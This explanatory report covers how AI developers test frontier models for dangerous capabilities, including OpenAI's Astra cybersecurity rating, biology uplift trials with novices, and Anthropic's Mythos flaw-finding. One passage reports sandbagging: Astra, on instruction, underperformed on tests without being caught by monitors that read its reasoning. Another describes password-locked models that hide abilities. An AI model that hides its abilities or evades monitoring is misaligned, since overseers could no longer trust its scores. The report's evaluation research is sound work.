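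By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations. The new rules mostly concern how well OpenAI contains and monitors its models and whether the models behave as intended. They add checks at more stages but do little to specify how experts should confirm a dangerous capability.

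### Microsoft's and G42's triggers

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) starts with benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, which it treats as leading indicators of dangerous capabilities. Microsoft runs its most advanced models through these benchmarks during and after the main training, before release, and at least every six months afterwards. A model that performs at the frontier on them goes on to a deeper capability assessment.

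The deeper assessment examines three risks: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Microsoft's staff may fine-tune the model (train it further on the task), connect it to tools, or have several copies work together. They can also bring in outside experts. The staff then rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and company executives or their delegates make the final decision on deployment.

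General benchmarks take few resources to run, and developers run them anyway. They are a sensible screen for dangerous abilities if those abilities grow along with general ones. They are less reliable for a specialised model, such as one trained mainly on biological data, which could be dangerous in its own field but unimpressive elsewhere.

Under its *Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025), the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 begins in-depth evaluations if preliminary ones cannot rule out a hazardous capability. An inconclusive preliminary result therefore leads to further testing, whereas OpenAI's advisory group can decide how to handle one. The in-depth evaluations add prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools, and a governance board of G42 executives oversees the process.

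G42's rule still has an exception for a model that scores below another company's model on relevant public benchmarks, if evaluators have already found the other model to be safely below the threshold. G42 then presumes that its own model is too. That is reasonable if both scores reflect the models' best performance, but if G42 has tested its own model carelessly, it may be relying on a score that understates the model's capabilities.

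### Models that look safe because of weak elicitation

All three designs depend on the quick test drawing out most of what a model can do. If it doesn't, the model scores low and never reaches the experts who might have found the capability. The gap between what a quick test shows and what the model can do can be large, as it was for GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer-overflow benchmark.

OpenAI tries to limit the problem by testing models at their highest settings, with the best available tools, and in a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, so that testers don't mistake a refusal for an inability. Under the framework, OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

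METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured how much changes made after a model's initial training improve its performance in *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (2024). OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised its success rate on a set of autonomous tasks by about 26 percentage points. METR's attempts to improve the model with better prompts and tools added about 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. A tester who spends a few weeks trying to draw out a model's capabilities may therefore miss gains that the developer can achieve later.

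The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* in 2025 to make this work more systematic. An elicitation experiment gives a model the same tasks with different prompts, tools or training, and measures how much each change helps. Researchers need to develop the changes on one set of tasks and measure them on another, because choosing the best of many prompts inflates its score on the tasks used to choose it. Each method also needs a similar number of attempts, or gains from extra attempts may be mistaken for gains from a better prompt.

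Comparing methods of eliciting a model's abilities can show which works best, but not how much ability they all missed. To measure that, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples of the task was often enough to recover it fully.

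These models work like the blind samples that agencies send to drug-testing laboratories. The result is encouraging for tasks that people can demonstrate, but the paper warns that the method may be unreliable when nobody can supply good examples, such as when a model is better at the task than any human expert. An artificially locked model may also be easier to unlock than one that developed the same behaviour in ordinary training.

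A model could hide an ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model in September 2026, to underperform in tests without being noticed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected by monitors that read its written reasoning. A developer therefore cannot rely on those monitors to show that a low score reflects a model's actual ability. The result is not evidence that Astra underperforms by choice, because it was following instructions.

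Under the 2025 framework, evaluators can respond to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability. A developer that chose the second option would send some low-scoring models to the experts.

### Bias and delay in simulated testing

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled what happens when developers test a series of increasingly capable models. In their simulations, testing fails when estimates of danger are biased or when testers learn too late that a model has crossed a threshold. Two causes of these failures are uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and competition between developers.

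Bias also causes delay. Suppose that a test understates a capability by an amount b, the capability grows by g a month, and testers measure it every T months. They will then notice that it has crossed a threshold after an average of about

b / g + T / 2

months. If capability doubles every six months and weak elicitation reveals only half of it, the bias alone causes a six-month delay. Testing every six months adds about three more. More frequent testing can remove most of those three months, but it does nothing about the other six. The faster capabilities grow, the shorter the delay from a given bias, although models will also advance further during each month of it.

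The simulations describe a mechanism and do not estimate how late real developers are. They assume that testers can measure danger on a single scale, with some error, whereas real claims also depend on the actor.

### Three decisions before confirmation

Developers have several times tightened safeguards because of a result that they had not confirmed.

| Date | Model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons |
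| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treated it as High in biology |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI could not rule out Critical in cybersecurity |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI designated it Critical in cybersecurity |

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why Anthropic added new safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The safeguards made the model harder to steal and blocked a narrow set of requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The model had done better than earlier ones on tests of relevant knowledge, and in a small trial it had helped people write better plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic said it had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold that would require the safeguards. It called the step precautionary and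 provisional, and released the model the same day without further tests to settle the question.

ChatGPT agent can browse the web and use software on a person's behalf. OpenAI based its decision on biology tests that included questions from specialists and laboratory problem-solving exercises. It wrote in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, that there was no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI again applied the safeguards at release without waiting for a confirming study. Three weeks later, it described the evidence about GPT-5 in almost the same words.

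OpenAI had prepared for both ratings. It announced stronger biology safeguards in June 2025, when it expected its models to approach a High rating. In December, Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that the company was planning as though new models could pose a high risk and was strengthening them for defensive security work.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, followed two months later. OpenAI had tested it on hacking puzzles, known software flaws and simulated networks. The company considered strong results on all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It gave the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The safeguards again took effect at launch, before any in-depth assessment had established whether the model had reached it.

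### Astra's move from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI went on to reach a firm conclusion about the same model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities.

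OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, describes the evidence behind the Critical designation. It does not date each test, but it says OpenAI had run additional evaluations since its earlier assessment.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. However, Astra might have seen some of the flaws in its training data, and a perfect score doesn't show how far its ability extends beyond the test. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. On this version, Astra took control of the target program much more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two flaws that had not been public.

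Experts then directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it turned an ordinary user account into one with full control.

These results are the best part of the evidence because Astra could not have memorised attacks on unpublished flaws. They are also easy to verify by running the attacks. The validation stage used new data and a partly different method because it moved from known flaws to unknown ones in real products.

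The step from those successes to the Critical threshold took more judgement. The threshold requires working attacks of every severity on "many" hardened critical systems, without human intervention. OpenAI described expert-led work on one browser and one operating system, but named neither. It did not say how much the experts guided the model or how many attempts failed. The evidence clearly shows that Astra can find and exploit serious new flaws. It supports less firmly the claim that Astra meets the threshold, although attacks on two such systems give a company good reason to act before it has seen attacks on many more.

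The designation also exposed a gap in the rules, because OpenAI had not published a standard for Critical safeguards. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met such a standard, and OpenAI said in it that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, and designated Astra Critical four days later. It said that the safeguards were sufficient for release, but it was still promising a revised framework, so outsiders could not check that judgement against a published standard.

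### The case for acting on an unconfirmed flag

A missed capability can do far more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A false alarm mostly causes delay, expense and inconvenience. However, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged its limits would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

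Let p be the probability that a flagged capability is real, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. If the safeguards work, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M, and applying them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. A developer should therefore act when

M / F > (1 − p) / p

In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, 16% of the flagged ones were real. In that case, acting on a flag would be right if a miss were more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

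The same calculation shows when a confirming test would change the decision. If the validation stage in that example failed to confirm a flag, the probability that the capability was real would fall from 16% to about 2%. The developer should then remove the safeguards, unless a miss would be more than about 51 times as harmful as a false alarm. Above that ratio, the safeguards should stay whatever the second test's result, because the test misses 10% of real cases.

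Where a developer falls in that range depends on how likely a missed capability is to cause a disaster. Suppose the disaster would cost $200 billion and unnecessary precautions would cost $500 million. The ratio of the expected cost of a missed capability to the cost of unnecessary precautions would be 400 if every missed capability led to the disaster, but 20 if only one in 20 did. At a ratio of 20, the developer should go by the second test's result. People who agree about a model's test results can therefore still disagree about whether to keep restricting it, because they may estimate the likelihood of disaster differently.

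A few weeks of unnecessary caution does much less harm than several years of it, while most of the harm from a missed capability may be irreversible. Developers therefore have good reason to act at once and then run the confirming test quickly, as OpenAI did with Astra.

### The case against ratings that nobody resolves

Critics of precautionary ratings can accept the safeguards, and their strongest complaint is that the ratings convey too little information. "Cannot rule out" reflects the tests as much as the model. A developer might use those words because a model performed alarmingly well or because its tests had become too easy to distinguish a dangerous model from a merely good one. The phrase could mean a 5% chance that the model is dangerous or a 90% chance.

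Unresolved ratings also accumulate. Once a company has built safeguards for one model, applying them to the next costs relatively little, so the company has little reason to fund an expensive study of whether either model needs them. OpenAI's almost identical statements about ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 fit this pattern. Without studies that confirm some warnings and reject others, nobody can calculate how often the quick tests raise false alarms, which makes later warnings harder to interpret.

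OpenAI's wording usually distinguishes a firm finding that a model has reached a threshold from a decision to treat it as if it had. OpenAI "treated" GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but said that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026, however, it wrote that it had "assessed" earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High threshold. A reader could easily take this to mean that every earlier High rating rested on a firm finding. Better evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol would not settle what the weaker GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

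Both positions can be right about the same rating, because one concerns the safeguards and the other concerns what the company tells the public. A developer could apply strict safeguards when it sees a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and publish that estimate. It could also say what result would change its mind and when it expects to have it. These details would make the rating much easier to distinguish from a confirmed finding, and the company would not have to wait before acting.

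### One company running both stages

Business Standard reported in November 2026 that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies that develop the models. A company can arrange three of the four kinds of independence described earlier by itself: new tasks, a different method and a separate team. OpenAI's work on Astra used new tasks and a partly different method, but the company did not say whether the people who ran the expert-led tests had also worked on the automated ones.

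Quick tests and expert assessments may both fail to elicit the same ability if they use the same version of the model with the same tools. Skilled experts can compensate by trying approaches that an automated test lacks, which is a good reason to use them. However, they can do this only for the models they receive, and the company's own quick tests largely determine which models those are.

A developer that clears its own model can release it earlier and with fewer restrictions, so outsiders should be more sceptical of a clearance than of a warning. OpenAI's Critical designation is more credible because it brought stricter controls and limited what the company could sell. But developers also have some incentive to report danger, since a dangerous model is impressive, and OpenAI sells security tools.

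How easily outsiders can check a claim also depends on the type of claim. Anyone with the right software can check a working attack, and the makers of the affected programs will do so when they fix the flaws. Whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a biological weapon is much less clear-cut, and the company is interpreting a standard it wrote itself. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a policy organisation, praised OpenAI's disclosures about Astra but objected that OpenAI had set the threshold, designed the scale and made the assessment. The institute argued that outsiders therefore couldn't tell how OpenAI's Critical rating compares with other developers' ratings.

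Under OpenAI's framework, the company will arrange outside testing of capabilities if it considers deeper testing warranted and "when available and feasible". The September post on Astra included no results from the agencies and organisations mentioned in the August post. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations work with its internal systems. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the organisations' initial assessments focus on alignment (whether models behave as intended) and safeguards, so they will not directly retest whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

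## Biological uplift: written tests, then a trial in a laboratory

When Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their biology safeguards in 2025, neither had confirmed that its model could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. Much of the evidence for that claim came from written tests, on which models had begun to outscore experts. That summer, the research group Active Site tested the claim in a laboratory, with 153 novices and harmless materials. Novices who could use AI models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than those with only the internet.

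A correct answer from a model leads to a working experiment only if several things go right:

1. The model knows the answer.
2. The novice asks a question that draws it out.
3. The novice can tell good advice from bad.
4. The novice can carry out the advice by hand.
5. The novice can do this at every stage of a long procedure, with suitable materials and equipment.

Written tests measure only whether a model answers questions correctly. Studies of novices using a model at a computer also measure whether the novices can get good answers from it and recognise them. A laboratory trial is needed to find out whether novices can act on those answers.

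### What the written tests found

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the full test has 279 questions, 172 of them with images, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it picks out all the true ones.

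The leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialties scored 22.1%, according to a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts in early 2025, but that it was unclear how much this would help a novice in a laboratory.

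These scores show that the model did better than the experts on some hard problems, but it still got more than half of the questions wrong. Some of its wrong answers were probably nearly right, since one misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong. But a novice who relies on a model through weeks of work needs it to be right most of the time, and a model can beat an expert on the VCT without being right that often.

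For several years, developers used tests like these mainly for reassurance. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes their reasoning that a model unable to pass a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. This is a fair way to use a broad first test if the testers have drawn out the model's best performance. But models soon began to pass. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on a test of fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that experts scored with internet access. Developers can't take reassurance from a high score, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous either.

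### Novices at a computer

Early studies of people using models found little uplift. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a small and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. In an exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams with and without a model wrote attack plans of similar quality. Newer models gave more uplift in a controlled trial listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). People did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

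Zhang and colleagues ran a broader study with 57 novices, eight sets of biology problems and several mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. All participants had the internet, and some also had the models. They could spend up to 13 hours on the longest problems. Experts had taken some of the same tests without AI, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
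|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |

The novices without models got about one in 16 questions right on the VCT, which is what random guessing would score on its shortest questions. With models, they beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts also took.

Zhang and colleagues report that, overall, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without. But that figure is an odds ratio, meaning the odds of a right answer with models divided by the odds without them. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4.

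The study has two weaknesses as evidence about novices in general. Only ten people, none with a science background, took the multiple-choice and short written tests, each answering many questions over two months. Participants also knew whether they had access to models, which could have affected their effort.

The advantage disappeared on one problem set, where Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key published paper for a virology design problem. Novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. The researchers suspect that models had mostly been helping people find the right information, which the paper now supplied. This is weak evidence, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

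Models alone often did better than novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the best model scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. Novices therefore did not make full use of the models, even when the whole task was on a screen.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The trial is the largest public experiment of its kind. Two earlier laboratory studies had eight and ten participants.

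Participants came from the Boston area and had at most two weeks of experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 participants had only the internet. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI models.

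Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and quantifying RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The researchers announced in advance that their main measure would be the share of participants who completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Together, these tasks model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The counts in the table follow from the success rates, ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues report.

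| Task | With models (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three central tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

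On the main measure, 5.2% of the group with models succeeded, against 6.6% of the internet group. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though the difference in growing cells came closest. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, against 63% of those without. That difference is significant when considered alone, but it is one of several comparisons and excludes people who dropped out. Participants with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

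The AI models seem to have helped people get further in tasks even when they did not finish them. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of those steps, the share of people who got that far was larger in the group with models than in the group without. Someone who gets ahead early in a task tends to stay ahead, so the 22 comparisons are not independent evidence. A statistical model of this progress put the probability that access to AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

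As a validation stage, the trial differed greatly from the written tests because it used new tasks and judged success by physical measurements. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from. The trial's funding and staffing were less independent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial, and staff from the three companies whose models it tested helped design and run it. Blind assessment left the Forum and the companies' staff little opportunity to influence the results.

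After the trial ended, the researchers lowered one pass mark, the amount of virus required for success, to a fifth of its original level because the supplied materials had made the first target unrealistic. They did this before finding out which participants had used models, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

### What nine successes can show

Researchers explain the gap between the written tests and the trial in three ways: the trial was too small to detect a real effect, the written tests measured the wrong thing, or the models were not yet good enough. More than one of these can be true.

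Only nine people completed the three central tasks, four with models and five without. If models made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either group. If models doubled the chance of success, we would expect about six of the nine to come from the group with models, but four or fewer would still come from that group about 14% of the time. If models made success five times as likely, four or fewer would come from that group less than 1% of the time.

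A result refutes a claim if it would have been very unlikely were the claim true. If the result gives the claim no support but could easily have occurred with the claim true, it only fails to confirm it. The trial failed to confirm, but did not refute, the claim that models double a novice's chance of success. Someone who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely would now give the doubling a probability of about 29%. The same calculation for a fivefold effect gives about 3%, which is close to a refutation for these tasks and models.

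The trial was too small because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people in each group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A new trial with the same tasks would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

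The trial rules out the expected gain as a difference in success rates, but not as a ratio. The planned success rates differ by 21.6 percentage points, and the trial's 95% interval for the difference ends at 6.9 points. The planned rates also imply that models make success 2.15 times as likely, and the trial's interval for the ratio includes that value. When success is rare, even a large multiple adds few successes, though it could still matter if many people tried.

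*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a stricter way to report such results, called equivalence testing. Before a study, researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They can claim that a model is safe in this respect only if the whole likely range of effects falls below that limit. The Active Site result, whose interval ends at 2.62, would pass with a fivefold limit, which the paper uses as an example, but would fail with a twofold one.

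A limit of fivefold uplift may be too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of that size with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Anyone who would act on a smaller increase in risk needs a lower limit and therefore a larger trial.

Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks, which gives more statistical power than the nine completions alone. They estimated that models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They put the probability that models help at all at 85.5%. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.3 times (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35).

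These estimates suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers devised the analysis after seeing that few people had succeeded. The analysis also assumes that effects on different tasks are similar enough for results on one to help estimate the effect on another. The figure of 1.4 is therefore best treated as a new discovery-stage result, which a later trial could test with the same analysis, fixed in advance.

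### Bad advice as well as unpractised hands

Some biologists had expected this kind of result because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot easily put into words. On this view, the written tests failed to measure the knowledge that laboratory work requires. Participants in both groups most often named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. Hong and colleagues add that experts write test questions in precise technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer.

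In the trial, more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which counts against a simple version of this argument. Growing cells was supposed to be difficult without a teacher because it depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye. The tasks that nearly everyone failed involved more planning as well as manual work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the cause in participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The analysis, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, focused on DNA assembly. Participants had to choose the right starting materials before touching any equipment, and they could do this entirely at a computer.

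The notebooks showed that many participants with models had requested several options for materials and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 who requested materials were using the wrong ones, and another four had the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) completed the task. The original data had suggested that participants chose materials well, because 56 of the 60 requested the correct ones. The 12 who succeeded were only 21% of those 56, and the other 44 seemed to have failed at the laboratory work.

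The models had often given the bad advice themselves. Because many participants never got good advice, the trial did not simply show that good advice is useless to people without laboratory skills. The result is also weaker evidence against written tests in general. A test of whether a model can choose the right materials for a novice who describes the problem badly, which the VCT did not measure, might have predicted much of the failure.

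Still, 41% probably overstates how well a typical novice would do with correct advice. The 29 who had a workable plan may have been more careful or more able than the others, and so better at the manual work too, yet most of them still failed. A future trial could separate the two causes by giving a third group written instructions that experts had confirmed were correct. If that group also failed, better advice from a model would be unlikely to help novices much.

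Manual skill may also become less of an obstacle. Chan and colleagues describe three laboratory experiments in which a robot followed instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and correctly assembled DNA. A novice with access to such a robot would need less practice than the trial's participants did. People with some training, whom the trial did not include, may benefit more than novices because they ask better questions and catch more mistakes.

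### Newer models

The trial used only models from mid-2025, and participants did most of their work before they got access to GPT-5, about two weeks before the end. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly written questions better, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Chan and colleagues cite another analysis, whose researchers argue that tacit knowledge is a smaller barrier than people assume and that current models can accurately guide someone through a sensitive procedure.

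These are good reasons to doubt that the 2025 result still holds, but they too are evidence only about the advice that models give on a screen. Better advice removes one cause of failure in the trial, and how much this helps depends on how many novices would still fail at the laboratory work. As of early November 2026, no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published.

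Other recent tests suggest that models still make mistakes that matter in a laboratory. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests AI systems on designing experiments in simulated laboratories, which mostly use results from real ones. The strongest model averaged less than 50 points out of 100. The most common experimental error by Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models, was accepting an explanation without running a test that could rule out the alternatives. These tasks require original research, so a low score does not show that the same model would give a novice bad advice about a standard procedure.

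OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, released in November, introduces a test of 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from the polished images in scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and conflicting results of ordinary work. The new test may predict usefulness in a laboratory better than earlier ones, but only a comparison with laboratory results can establish that.

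Trials take so long that their results are often out of date by the time they are published. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. A member of the trial team argues in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that researchers should run such trials every six months, and that finding capable staff is a bigger obstacle than funding.

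Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how uplift rises with scores on written tests. Researchers could then predict the uplift from a new model and save human trials for occasional checks and worrying predictions. The idea is promising, but there is not yet enough data to use it for laboratory work. Estimating the relationship would take several laboratory trials with models of different ability, and only one sizeable trial has been run.

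### Testing with harmless stand-ins

Researchers cannot responsibly settle the original claim by asking novices to make a dangerous virus, so they have to use a harmless task that requires similar skills and then judge whether the result would carry over. In the Active Site trial, the cells carried no human pathogens, the virus does not cause disease, and the materials for one task were unrelated to those for the next. Completing every task did not amount to carrying out a full procedure for making anything harmful.

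The trial was easier than the real task in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and simplified some of the work, which made success easier. But participants could not ask anyone for help, study at home or continue after eight weeks. These conditions applied to both groups, so they distorted the measured uplift only if they changed the advantage of having a model. The trial understated the uplift if models are most useful for preparation that it left out, and may have overstated it if the real task takes more manual skill. The GovAI article says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate uplift.

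The VCT, used in the discovery stage, also leaves out hazardous material. Even if the trial's results had matched those of the written tests, both could have been wrong about the dangerous task for the same reason. Toxicologists have a similar problem when an animal test does not reliably predict harm to humans, but they can give the animal the actual chemical.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar but distinct safe tasks. As a minimum standard, they suggest, for example, that performance on the first task should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on the second. That would rule out the worst stand-ins for dangerous tasks, but would leave up to three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers would still have to assume that the relationship extends to a dangerous task that nobody has tested.

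Proteins redesigned by AI present the same difficulty. A program can propose a new version of a protein and predict that it will still work. If the original is dangerous, making the new version to check the prediction could create the hazard. Researchers can instead use the program on harmless proteins, make the redesigned versions and measure whether they work.

Chan and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which harmless proteins designed by AI worked. Some designed antibacterial enzymes were about as efficient as natural ones, and a newly designed fluorescent protein glowed. In another project, 97% of a set of short antibacterial molecules were active. The scientists ran these tests to make useful proteins, not to measure a hazard, but the results show that computer designs can work in a laboratory.

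They are weaker evidence of how far to trust a prediction for a particular protein. Suppose a laboratory makes a program's 50 highest-ranked designs and 40 work. The program may have ranked them well, or 80% of all its designs may work regardless of rank. The laboratory can find out by also making some low-ranked designs. It should also test several types of harmless protein, because a program that reliably redesigns a simple enzyme may fail on a protein with a more complicated function.

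Even a good prediction about a single protein would not show that someone could cause severe harm with it. Chan and colleagues distinguish between designing a protein that works, building a living organism that works, and producing one that is dangerous. Researchers can test the design step with a harmless stand-in, but the later steps need separate evidence.

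## Software flaws reported by Claude Mythos Preview, then checked by people

A security engineer can test a reported software flaw directly on a private copy of the program, whereas biosecurity researchers have to test with harmless stand-ins. In 2026, Anthropic produced an unusually large set of flaw reports by using a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search widely used software. It hired outside firms to check what the model found.

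### The April 2026 claim

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) said that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. It also said the model had found thousands of other flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four levels. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers early access so that they could fix their software first.

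The announcement claimed that the model can find serious flaws and that it has found thousands of them. A few verified flaws are enough to support the first claim, but the second depends on how many of the model's reports are correct. Each report therefore needs to be checked for whether the flaw exists and whether it is as serious as the model rated it.

Outsiders could check very little in April, because more than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes of some reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and anyone can recompute it later to confirm that the document has not changed. Like preregistration, this stops a company from rewriting its claim afterwards, but it does not show that the claim is correct.

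### From the model's report to a public advisory

One of the reports was about MinIO, a program for storing large amounts of data. The full process for a report has five stages.

1. Anthropic gives the model a copy of the program in an isolated environment and asks it to find a flaw. The model reads the code, runs the program to test its suspicions, and writes a report with steps for reproducing the problem. It rated the MinIO flaw critical.
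2. One of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw and rates its severity again. If the flaw is real, the firm writes a report for the maintainers, the people who look after the program. A firm rated the MinIO flaw high.
3. The maintainers receive the report and make their own assessment. MinIO's settled on medium.
4. The maintainers write and release a fix. For high and critical flaws from Mythos Preview, this took an average of two weeks in the programme's first months.
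5. The maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, a public notice that tells users about the flaw. Many flaws also receive an entry in the international CVE catalogue.

Before any person sees a report, a second copy of Mythos Preview judges whether the flaw is real and interesting. This filter costs little to run, but the second copy probably makes many of the same mistakes as the first, as the experiments with AI judges suggest.

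Some flaws have a better automatic check. When a program uses memory it should not, a monitoring tool can detect the error as it happens, without relying on the model's judgment. Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier Claude model found 112 bugs in the Firefox browser, all of them real. But the tool cannot detect whether a program gives a user too much access, or measure how much harm a flaw could do.

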